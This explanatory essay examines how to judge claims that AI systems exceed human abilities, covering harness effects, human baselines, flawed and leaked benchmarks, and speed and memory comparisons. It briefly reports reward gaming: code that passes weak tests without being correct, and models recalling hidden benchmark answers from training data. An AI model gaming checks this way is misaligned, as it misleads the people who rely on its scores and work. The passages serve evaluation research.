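# Where AI systems already exceed human abilities, and how to judge it

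## What is being compared, and what "exceeds" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems perform far above people at some abilities and below them at others, so whether AI exceeds humans has to be judged one ability at a time. No human player can beat the best chess programs. Chatbots solve competition mathematics that would defeat nearly all adults, yet some cannot reliably read an analog clock. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, reports uneven results. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, within the contest's limit of four and a half hours. On ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the best model compared got 50.6% right, while people got about 90%. Robots succeeded at 12% of real household tasks.

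### Specialised systems, general models and agents

A specialised system, such as a chess engine, does only one task or one family of tasks. A general model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from broad data and can attempt many kinds of task. The model is only the trained network. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the product that a customer uses. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. An agent is a general model set up to take many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, for instance to find a fault in a program, repair it and run the tests again.

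The software around a model in a test is its harness (Bengio and colleagues call it "scaffolding"). The harness assembles the text the model receives, runs the tools the model calls, retries after errors, summarises the record when it grows too long, and ends the run. All of this affects the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on the software-engineering tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, the harness Anthropic sells with its models.

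The gap was larger on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made of unfamiliar game-like puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a harness where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% in one that preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. The higher score also cost less, at $19,000 against $26,000. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits the same two changes for an earlier gain with the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

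The average effect is smaller than in these cases. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) fitted a statistical model to scores from many benchmarks and found that the spread between models was 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. However, its equation gives each harness a single effect for all models, so a harness that helps one model and hurts another will appear to make little difference. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared changes of harness with plain reruns of the same harness and found real differences for particular pairings of model and harness, with the direction depending on the model. In *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks in five harnesses, one model scored 9.2 points below its own average when it ran in Claude Code. A score therefore measures a model and harness together, and any comparison with people applies to that pair.

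### How general models acquire their abilities

To begin training a model, developers gather an enormous amount of text, cut it into short pieces called tokens, and have a neural network (layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength) predict each token from those before it. After a wrong guess, an algorithm adjusts the strengths slightly to make the right token more likely next time. This continues for weeks or months, over billions or trillions of examples. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) illustrates the process with the 15 puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles into order. Bhatia writes each solved game as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The first sixteen tokens describe the starting board, each later one names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the solution. A network that can continue such sentences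 is in effect choosing moves, although nobody has told it the rules. A model trained on human writing likewise learns grammar, facts and methods insofar as they help it predict what comes next. It learns less about subjects that appear less in that writing. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

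Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which researchers call reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, comes later. The model produces attempts at a problem, and a program marks each one by comparing a mathematical result with the known answer, putting a proof through a proof checker, or running code against a set of tests. In the simplest version, a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. The training algorithm then makes passing attempts more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, bases its reward on people's preferences between answers, which are noisy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that automatic marks are usually more dependable, but that passes may be rare on hard problems and the marks tend to capture a narrow notion of quality. The marks can also be wrong, and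 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of code that passes weak tests without being correct.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), called the method the major new training stage of 2025 and observed that models trained this way learn to break a problem into intermediate calculations. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that every version of reinforcement learning it tested raised a base model's scores in both mathematics and code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the score rose from 58.5% to between 78.0% and 84.2%. On AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, it rose from 7.7% to between 11.4% and 14.3%. The paper also examines errors on another mathematics test, where faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, so the improvement was not only in how the models laid out their answers.

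### Why this training predicts an uneven profile

According to Karpathy's *Verifiability*, a model can practise a task if it can start new attempts at will, make a great many of them, and have each one rewarded automatically. Mathematics, programming and puzzles with right answers meet all three conditions. Strategy and creative work mostly do not, so there a model depends on imitation or on whatever carries over from its other training. One would then expect an uneven profile, commonly called "jagged", in which a system is far above people at some tasks and below them at others that people find no harder.

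Where developers direct their effort also matters. Checkability cannot be the whole explanation, since a program could mark clock readings as easily as sums. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) treats training as limited to a fixed total of adjustments to the network, and proves that if these keep going to a few abilities, the gains must differ by at least a certain amount. The proof allows for an exception when abilities share machinery, because they can then improve together.

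The evidence on how much checkable tasks share with other tasks complicates Karpathy's account. One of the models in *Where and What to Reward?* trained on chat, with a learned judge in place of an answer key. It scored 79.2% on the mathematics test, against 79.8% for a model trained on checked mathematics, so practice in one area clearly carried over to another. But skill at checkable tasks did not determine how well a model did at the rest. Models with nearly the same scores in mathematics and code ranged from 64.2 to 79.4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests.

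Researchers can study how gaps arise more closely in very small networks. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained networks to predict the next state of a simple game. The board had five slots, each with a running total, and only the total in slot 1 affected what came next. He then tested whether a simple classifier could recover the totals from the network's internal state. It recovered slot 1 in 97–98% of cases and the other slots in 5–10%. The networks had learned the part of the arithmetic that their goal required and little of the rest. Nobody has yet shown that large models develop in the same way, and Tsiokos leaves that test to future work.

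When an AI system's abilities are uneven, good average performance is a poor guide to how well it will handle a user's next question. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes this its central point and cites a field experiment with management consultants in which AI improved work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar.

The low points of the profile have moved as models have improved. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, describes trying Anthropic's newest model on several long projects. He found that simple errors were no longer the main problem. The model built an accurate course website that was joyless to read, and it did not notice the site's faults until he complained. It also wrote a 182-page research paper and cut nothing from it. This is one experienced user's judgement,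 and he did not score the results. Models also still make simple errors, particularly when they have to look at a picture, as a Google DeepMind benchmark from the same month showed.

### Better than whom, and better in what way

"Exceeds human ability" can mean that a system does better than the average adult, the typical expert, the best person alive or, harder still, any group of people working together. Each standard is higher if the people may use tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or another AI system.

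"Exceeds" usually refers to quality, but it can also mean that a system matches people's quality at greater speed or lower cost. Cost figures need particular care. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a widely repeated claim that models complete professional tasks a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. The figure covers only running the model and leaves out the time people spend specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into other work.

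A single average score can conceal unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a DeepMind benchmark of elementary questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly in one try, but their average fell to 85.8% when every repeated run on every close variant of a question had to be right. Of the wrong answers across all the models tested, 73% involved visual perception. The benchmark includes only questions that at least one of five models had already answered incorrectly, so its failure rates overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, and the drop between the two ways of scoring is more informative than the rates themselves.

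In research engineering, the work of writing and tuning machine-learning code, whether AI exceeds humans can depend on which sense of "exceeds" is used. Margondai and colleagues report a comparison on RE-Bench, a benchmark of such tasks. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. Most adults cannot program at all, so the agents exceeded the average adult at both time limits, but they exceeded experts only at the shorter one. The comparison dates from 2025 or earlier, and current agents might win at both limits, but reporting only the two-hour result would have misled readers at the time.

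### Questions to ask of any claim

A claim that AI has surpassed people at something can be checked against six questions.

- Which ability? "Medicine" is too broad. Naming a disease from a written case is an ability, and examining a patient is another.
- Which people? The measured performance of a stated group on the same test, under stated conditions, is the human baseline. A claim without one compares the system with an impression of what people can do.
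- With which aids, and on what budget? This applies to both sides. For the system it means the harness, the number of attempts and the money spent. For the people it means time, pay and tools; in one diagnosis study that Margondai and colleagues criticise, the physicians could use neither a search engine nor their colleagues.
- On what test? It matters who wrote and graded it, and whether the questions could have been in the model's training data.
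- By what margin? A lead of two or three points may be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same system.
- Does the result hold outside the test? Bengio and colleagues write of an "evaluation gap": systems often do better in controlled tests than in ordinary use.

The launch of GPT-6 Astra illustrates the third question. Many outlets compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later explained that the two figures came from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW had printed the comparison too. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. ARC Prize's comparison with people is more modest and much easier to assess, because it specifies the people, the measure and the margin. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This result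 doesn't show how Astra would fare against the best players.

Other claims specify very little. In November 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Comparing the model with the best people sets a demanding standard, but Brown names no domain, test or margin. Zvi quotes the claim in the review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, crediting the model with solving extremely hard problems but complaining that it often fails to work out what the user wanted. Both could be right, since the same model could surpass the best people in some branch of mathematics and still often misunderstand requests in everyday work.

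## Choosing the people and the test

To make a human baseline, researchers must decide whom to recruit and how many, what to pay them, how long to give them, which tools to allow, and which summary of their scores to compare with the machine's. Any of these choices can change the human score substantially, and developers often leave them out of their reports. Kevin Wei and co-authors published a checklist for human baselines in 2025 that covers design, recruitment, testing, analysis and write-up. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite them in noting that reports often place a model "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were.

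STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It recommends that developers describe the people they tested and how they found them, how the human version of the test differed from the model's, and what they did to get people's best work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the full standard. All three gave some of the recommended details, but coverage was inconsistent, and a few details appeared in none of them.

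### Whom to recruit, and on what terms

The choice of people to test depends on the claim. ARC Prize built ARC-AGI-3 to test how newcomers cope with unfamiliar puzzles, so it recruited 486 members of the public with no special training. According to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a visual harness, ten people tried each game, with a 30-minute cutoff. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether models can predict the outcomes of experiments, so its human participants had to be scientists. About three quarters held doctorates, and the organisers matched each person to questions in their own subfield so that a physicist's guesses about cell biology, for example, would not count as expert performance.

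Researchers also need to check the people they recruit. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter and excluded 31, among them people who had failed questions planted to catch inattention. It also discarded any answer where the participant recognised the study, because they might have remembered the result instead of predicting it. Even so, people who respond to a call on social media are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

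The human baseline depends partly on how much the people tested are paid and how hard they try. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems of the time beat the human baseline on six of them. For one reading task, the people were crowdworkers earning $3.60 an hour. On another task, where the pay is unknown, people got 18.2% of two-way choices wrong. On most tasks the humans answered only 100 questions, in one case 3% of the test, while the systems answered all of them. Low pay may therefore account for much of the reported superhuman performance in reading.

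*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing machine-learning experiments, chose and prepared its human participants far more carefully. It recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid each to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The researchers and the AI systems had the same time and computing budget, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the code for both. The researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. This rule isolates their own judgement, but it means the results don't show how the systems compare with researchers who can consult AI.

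Good baselines are expensive, so they are often small. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, drew on more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totalling 2,529 hours. The researchers still had to estimate how long a person would need for 21 of the 169 tasks. The professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks from the two more demanding collections, so a system that fails half of such tasks may be doing no worse than they did.

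### Mean, median or best

Whether AI appears to have overtaken a group of people can depend on whether a report gives only the group's average score or only its best. In the accounting study described below, the average accountant scored about 37% and the best attempts came close to 90%. GPT-5 scored about 69% on the same tasks, above the average accountant but below the best attempts.

*TasteVal* takes the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. This is a demanding standard, and it becomes more demanding as more people try the task. At least two experts try each one, and the best of two is usually much easier to beat than the best of fifty.

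SuperGLUE mostly combined several people's answers by majority vote, which measures the accuracy of a group rather than of a person. If five people each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right about 94% of the time. A system scoring 90% would then fall below the "human baseline" even though it beat every person in the group.

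Dropping people who fail also changes the result. *VISTA* explains that the ARC-AGI-3 baseline for each level is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed it, which excludes anyone who gave up or ran out of time. A game entered the benchmark only if at least two people independently finished all its levels. The baseline therefore describes people who can solve the puzzle, and it is stricter than the median of everyone who tried.

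### Twelve accountants

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports one of the most lopsided recent comparisons. Mercor, which ran it, hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. Each worked through four realistic month-end closes, searching a company's files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results. The accountants averaged about 37%, with scores ranging from 0% to almost 90%. Most of their attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Barton puts the cost of each marking criterion met at $0.21 for the model and $10.35 for an accountant on the median US wage.

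Mercor has a commercial interest in this subject. Contrary Research, an investor's research service, says the company earns its revenue mainly from expert-made data for AI training. Mercor gains when AI developers believe that existing tests are too easy and that they need experts to write harder ones. But Barton discloses most of what a reader needs to discount the result.

The first thing to discount is the number of people. Let p be the share of all accountants who could match the model on these tasks. If Mercor had drawn its 12 at random from the profession, the chance that none of them could match it would be (1 − p)^12. The largest p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

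(1 − p)^12 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

A system can beat all 12 people tested while up to 22% of the profession could still match it. Mercor would have needed to test 59 accountants to lower that upper bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. With only two people, the bound is 78%. The calculation assumes random sampling, but accountants who take on paid testing work may be better or worse than the rest.

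Twelve people are enough for a claim about the average. Even if accountants' scores had a standard deviation as wide as 30 points, the average of 12 would be uncertain by only about 19 points in either direction. A true average 19 points above the measured 37% would still be far below 100%. The study is therefore good evidence that Opus 5 beats the typical accountant on these four tasks, but weak evidence that almost no accountant could match it.

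The model's 20 successes in 20 independent attempts are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, by the same arithmetic. More attempts at the same four tasks would narrow that range but would not show how well the model would do on a fifth.

The tasks also explain much of the low human score. Mercor adapted them from a benchmark designed to defeat AI models, so they had accumulated requirements that were easy to miss and built on one another. Overlooking one number could ruin a score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to get about 30% and a mid-level one about 55%, so 37% is roughly what they predicted. It does not mean that accountants get most of their ordinary work wrong. In the study, they could not ask a colleague or rely on knowing the company's books from previous months, as they can at work. The study also did not test talking to clients or noticing that a request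 needs clarifying.

Models do much worse on the original benchmark. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, not including Opus 5, on 160 full-strength tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the marking criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight of its attempts, and on 58% of the tasks every model failed every attempt. In one published example, a model checked that the ledgers agreed and caught a minor labelling error, but missed the $23,500 of misclassified legal fees that the task was about. The benchmark covers only bookkeeping around the monthly close, and leaves out tax, audit and any task that requires asking a human a question.

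The best models now beat typical accountants who work alone and without AI at finding and combining figures in a prepared set of files.

### Wrong answers and leaked answers

Choosing the right people is of little use if the test is faulty, and some tests have wrong answer keys. Declerck and colleagues give an example from SuperGLUE in which a passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is "true". A careful human reader is marked wrong, while a system trained on thousands of similar questions may get the mark by picking up accidental patterns in how the key was made.

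The same problem affected the best-known test of AI programming. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real faults from open-source Python projects. The model is given the code and a description of the fault, and writes a repair that must pass hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular name for a new function. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

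OpenAI audited only problems that models found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems make up about a sixth of the 500. The best models at the time scored 80.9%, and flaws in the test may explain much of their shortfall from a perfect score.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in a model's training data. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the description did not call for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models over up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited a repair, including line numbers,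 when given little more than the problem's identification code. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks and reviewed the published cases by hand.

Contamination matters especially in comparisons with people, because it lets the model recall answers that the people have to work out. It is also hard to avoid when the questions come from public websites. The neuroscience researchers could ask their participants whether they had seen a study before, but a model's answer to that question would be much less reliable.

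OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

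If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must be passing some broken ones, equal to at least 10% of the benchmark. Some hidden tests check too little and accept incomplete repairs, which the engineers picked as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. On other broken tasks, a model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Because errors push the score in both directions, nobody can correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. Comparisons between two systems on the same tasks are less affected, but one system may have seen more of the answers. OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones count, but it published examples that outsiders can check.

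### Tests that are narrower than their names

A test with correct answers and no leaks can still measure less than its title suggests. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* reports that in February 2026 the top scores on three benchmarks of economically valuable work were 4%, 30% and 74%. The 4% came from real freelance projects that took people 29 hours on average. The 30% came from two-hour tasks that mixed the relevant facts with many irrelevant ones and that their writers had tuned to be hard for models. The 74% came from tasks devised by experts, which took about seven hours and supplied only the information needed. The scoring methods also differ. All three scores are now old, but even when they were new, quoting just one as a measure of AI's ability to do paid work would have badly misled readers.

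In November 2017, a Stanford group led by Pranav Rajpurkar and Jeremy Irvin presented CheXNet, a neural network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Andrew Ng, who co-wrote the paper, announced that it could diagnose pneumonia better than radiologists. The group had tested it on 420 X-rays that four radiologists also labelled. They scored CheXNet and each radiologist by agreement with the others, using F1, a measure that combines the share of cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that were correct. CheXNet scored 0.435, above the radiologists' average of 0.387 but slightly below the best radiologist's 0.442.

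The radiologists saw a single frontal image, without the side view and patient history they would normally use, a limitation the authors acknowledged. The comparison therefore covered one step in a diagnosis, under conditions that suited the network. The group made a more modest claim in its 2018 follow-up, which compared a new network with nine radiologists on 14 conditions. The network did better on one condition and worse on three, with no clear difference on the other ten, including pneumonia.

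John Zech and colleagues, also in 2018, tested whether such networks work in hospitals other than the ones they were trained on. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse at the other hospitals. They could also identify the hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia was far more common in one hospital's images than in the others', so a network could raise its score by recognising the hospital without learning much about lungs. Testing only on images from the training hospitals would not have revealed this.

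### When a test understates a system

Testers can also underestimate a system, an error that gets less attention. A system may fail because the testers gave it too little money, poor tools or a badly written prompt, which researchers call under-elicitation. One success under fair conditions shows that a system can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do the task in that set-up.

Benchek and colleagues measured the effect of budget by running five models on the accounting tasks at $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the criteria at $1, scoring zero on more than a third of the tasks, and 55.2% at $50. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 already met 47.2% at $1 and gained only 4.7 points over the whole range. A test at $1 alone would have made Muse Spark look four times as good as Fable, but at $50 Fable leads by about three points. Even $50 is less than an accountant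 on the median US wage earns in two hours, so limiting Fable to $1 in a comparison with people would have handicapped it for no good reason.

More resources do not always help. When the researchers removed the usual limit of five million tokens, the three models tested scored slightly lower, perhaps because the models kept exploring after finding their best answer. Changing the harness made little difference for most models on these tasks but raised Grok 4.5's score by 7.5 points. The harness matters far more on other tests, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. A practical remedy is to try several budgets and harnesses, publish all the results, and treat the best one as a lower limit on what the system can do.

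Safety measures can have the same effect. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues warn that readers often cannot tell whether a low score comes from a lack of knowledge, refusal or weak testing. STREAM therefore asks developers to state which safeguards were active.

The choice of questions can also understate a system's ability. Mercor built APEX-Accounting from sets of tasks on which three leading models had scored poorly. Benchek and colleagues concede that this may depress the scores of those models and their relatives, although successors to two of the three ranked first and third. Such a benchmark is useful for tracking progress because it leaves room for improvement, but it will underestimate how often the same models succeed at an accountant's more routine tasks.

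## Speed, memory and breadth of knowledge

Speed, memory capacity and stored knowledge can be measured in the same units for people and machines, such as words per minute and bits, so the gaps are easy to state. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, lists reading speed, working memory and amount of knowledge among the abilities in which AI beats every human (*State-of-the-art AI capabilities vs humans*, 2024). The list is right about speed and breadth of knowledge, but its claim about working memory compares two different things.

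### Reading and writing

Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction at 260, and most read non-fiction at 175 to 300. The norm of 300 often given in textbooks comes partly from an influential series of studies that used primary-school texts. Eye movements set part of the limit on reading speed. The eyes stop about four times a second and take in seven or eight letters each time, which works out at roughly 280 words a minute. Brysbaert also cites a review's conclusion that nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

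A 100,000-word book takes seven hours to read at 238 words a minute. Most adults would need between five and a half and nine and a half hours.

Developers rarely publish their models' reading speeds, but writing speed gives a lower limit, because a model reads many tokens at a time and writes only one at a time. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as writing 83 tokens a second. An English token averages about three quarters of a word, so the book comes to 133,000 tokens. Even at its writing speed, Gemini would finish the book in 27 minutes, about 16 times as fast as a person.

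The true figure is probably seconds. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter (connection strength) that it uses. K2 Horizon, a weaker but very fast model on the same leaderboard, has 375 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for any one token, according to its full name. Reading the book therefore takes about

2 × 23 billion × 133,000 ≈ 6 × 10^15 operations.

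PauseAI's claim that a 2024 model could read a book in 30 seconds is plausible. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, working at 40% of its rated speed, would need about two seconds, excluding attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention could make the total several times longer for a text this long, because the computation it ordinarily requires grows with the square of the text's length. Epoch AI describes a variant that needs less computation because it relates each token only to a fixed number of recent ones. Epoch AI also found that waiting times rise much less steeply with length in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Opus than in OpenAI's GPT models.

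However, a person who spends seven hours reading the book will still remember some of it next month, while the model can use it only as long as the text remains in its input.

Models also write much faster than people type. A Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, described in The New York Times (2024), found that they typed an average of 51 words a minute, with a small fraction reaching 120 or more. Gemini 4 Carbon writes about 3,700 words a minute (83 tokens a second), and Celeris-1, the fastest model that Artificial Analysis lists, writes about 75,000 (1,663 tokens a second).

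Many current models work through a problem at length before they begin to answer. On its most thorough setting, Claude Opus 5.5 takes 644 seconds to start a 500-token answer and another five to finish it. That is about 375 words at 35 words a minute, which is slower than the average typist. GPT-6 Astra on its low setting delivers an answer of the same length in 11 seconds. Typing speed also overstates how fast people can answer, because composing an answer takes them much longer than typing it.

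### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated how fast a person can think in bits per second rather than words per minute. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. An expert typist makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. One champion inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards reached 17.7 bits a second.

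The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Brysbaert's average reader takes in about 20 bits a second, assuming one bit per letter. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates only 3 to 4 bits a second for cognitive control, the selection of what to attend to. *The restless brain* cites estimates of up to 100 bits a second for conscious awareness.

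The main dispute is about movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. Paradromics, which develops brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, calculates that posture alone needs about 465 bits a second. It assumes that 14 groups of joints can each take ten positions and that the brain sets them ten times a second, which gives 14 × log₂(10) × 10.

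That calculation assumes every joint can jump to any position at any moment. Real postures depend on the ones before them, as letters in English do, so the true number must be lower. Sauerbrei's objection still limits what the 10 bits can mean. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the measure counts only actions that change the result of a given task, such as which key someone presses but not how hard. Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks.

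By the same measure, Gemini 4 Carbon writes at about 310 bits a second, roughly 30 times the rate of an expert typist. It works in sequence, since each token depends on those before it. Zheng and Meister argue that people also can follow only one train of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. However, a model's operator can save time by running a second copy alongside the first.

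### Working memory and context windows

Working memory is what a person can hold in mind and use over a few seconds. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its limit at about seven items. People can repeat about seven binary digits or about seven words, even though a binary digit carries one bit and a word carries about ten, so the limit applies to meaningful units, or "chunks", rather than bits. The letters F, B, I, C, I, A are two chunks for someone who knows of the FBI and the CIA, and six for someone who doesn't. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is nearer four chunks when people cannot rehearse or group the items.

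A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Artificial Analysis lists a window of a million tokens for nearly all the leading models and ten million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. A million tokens is enough for seven books of 100,000 words. PauseAI compares the seven items a person can hold in working memory with seven million words for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

A context window is more like an open book than working memory, because the model can consult the exact wording of its input at every step. A person with an open book can do the same, but far more slowly. The closer counterpart to working memory is the number of separate pieces of information a model can combine to reach an answer, which the size of the window does not measure.

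PauseAI also says that Gemini could "remember" 99% of those words. The figure appears to come from a test in which Google hid short statements in up to ten million tokens of other text and asked the model to retrieve them. The result shows that the model can find short statements in a long text, as a word processor's search function can, but not that it can use everything in its context window at once.

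Models perform less consistently on harder tests. *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last. GPT-3.5 sometimes did worse with the answer in the middle than with no documents. *NoLiMa* (2025), by Ali Modarressi and colleagues, removed the words shared by the question and the relevant passage, which make the passage easy to find. For example, a text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would ask who has been to Dresden, where the opera house is. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window.

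Newer models are much better at retrieving exact text from long conversations. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test in which a million tokens of conversation contained eight nearly identical requests. The model had to reproduce the reply to a particular one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months earlier, scored 18.5%. A person would need more than 50 hours to read that much text, and nobody could then repeat a chosen passage word for word from memory. Models are clearly better than people at this kind of retrieval. These tests don't compare how well models and people draw conclusions from facts scattered across such a text when the people have time to read it and take notes.

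PauseAI's claim that a model can "learn an entirely new language" in half a minute has a similar weakness. Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar, a word list and some translated sentences of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model's translations from English were nearly as good as those of a person who had studied the same materials, but the test covered only one language and one human learner. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all of the benefit of such a grammar book came from its translated examples rather than its explanations of the grammar.

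### How much people and models store

Thomas Landauer, a psychologist at Bell Communications Research, estimated how much people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. He gathered experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then answered questions minutes or days later. Many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so that even a vague memory would help. He compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to remove the effect of intelligent guessing, and divided the information retained by the time spent studying. The result was close to two bits a second for every kind of material. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) estimates the total over an adult's lifetime at about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, accurate to within a factor of ten or so.

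Zheng and Meister calculate an upper limit on how much a person could learn. Someone who absorbed information at the rate of a memory champion, without sleeping, for a hundred years would take in less than four gigabytes. Their limit for the brain's hardware is far higher, at roughly 50 terabytes, because the brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each could hold some five bits. Landauer also insisted on the difference between what people remember and what the brain could store, and titled a 1988 reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

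Researchers can control what a model is trained on. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that networks trained on artificial facts, in the form "USA, capital, Washington D.C.", could store at most two bits per parameter. It estimates that, at this rate, a model with seven billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Other work puts the limit closer to 3.6 bits per parameter.

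| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| What an adult remembers (Landauer) | about 10^9 |
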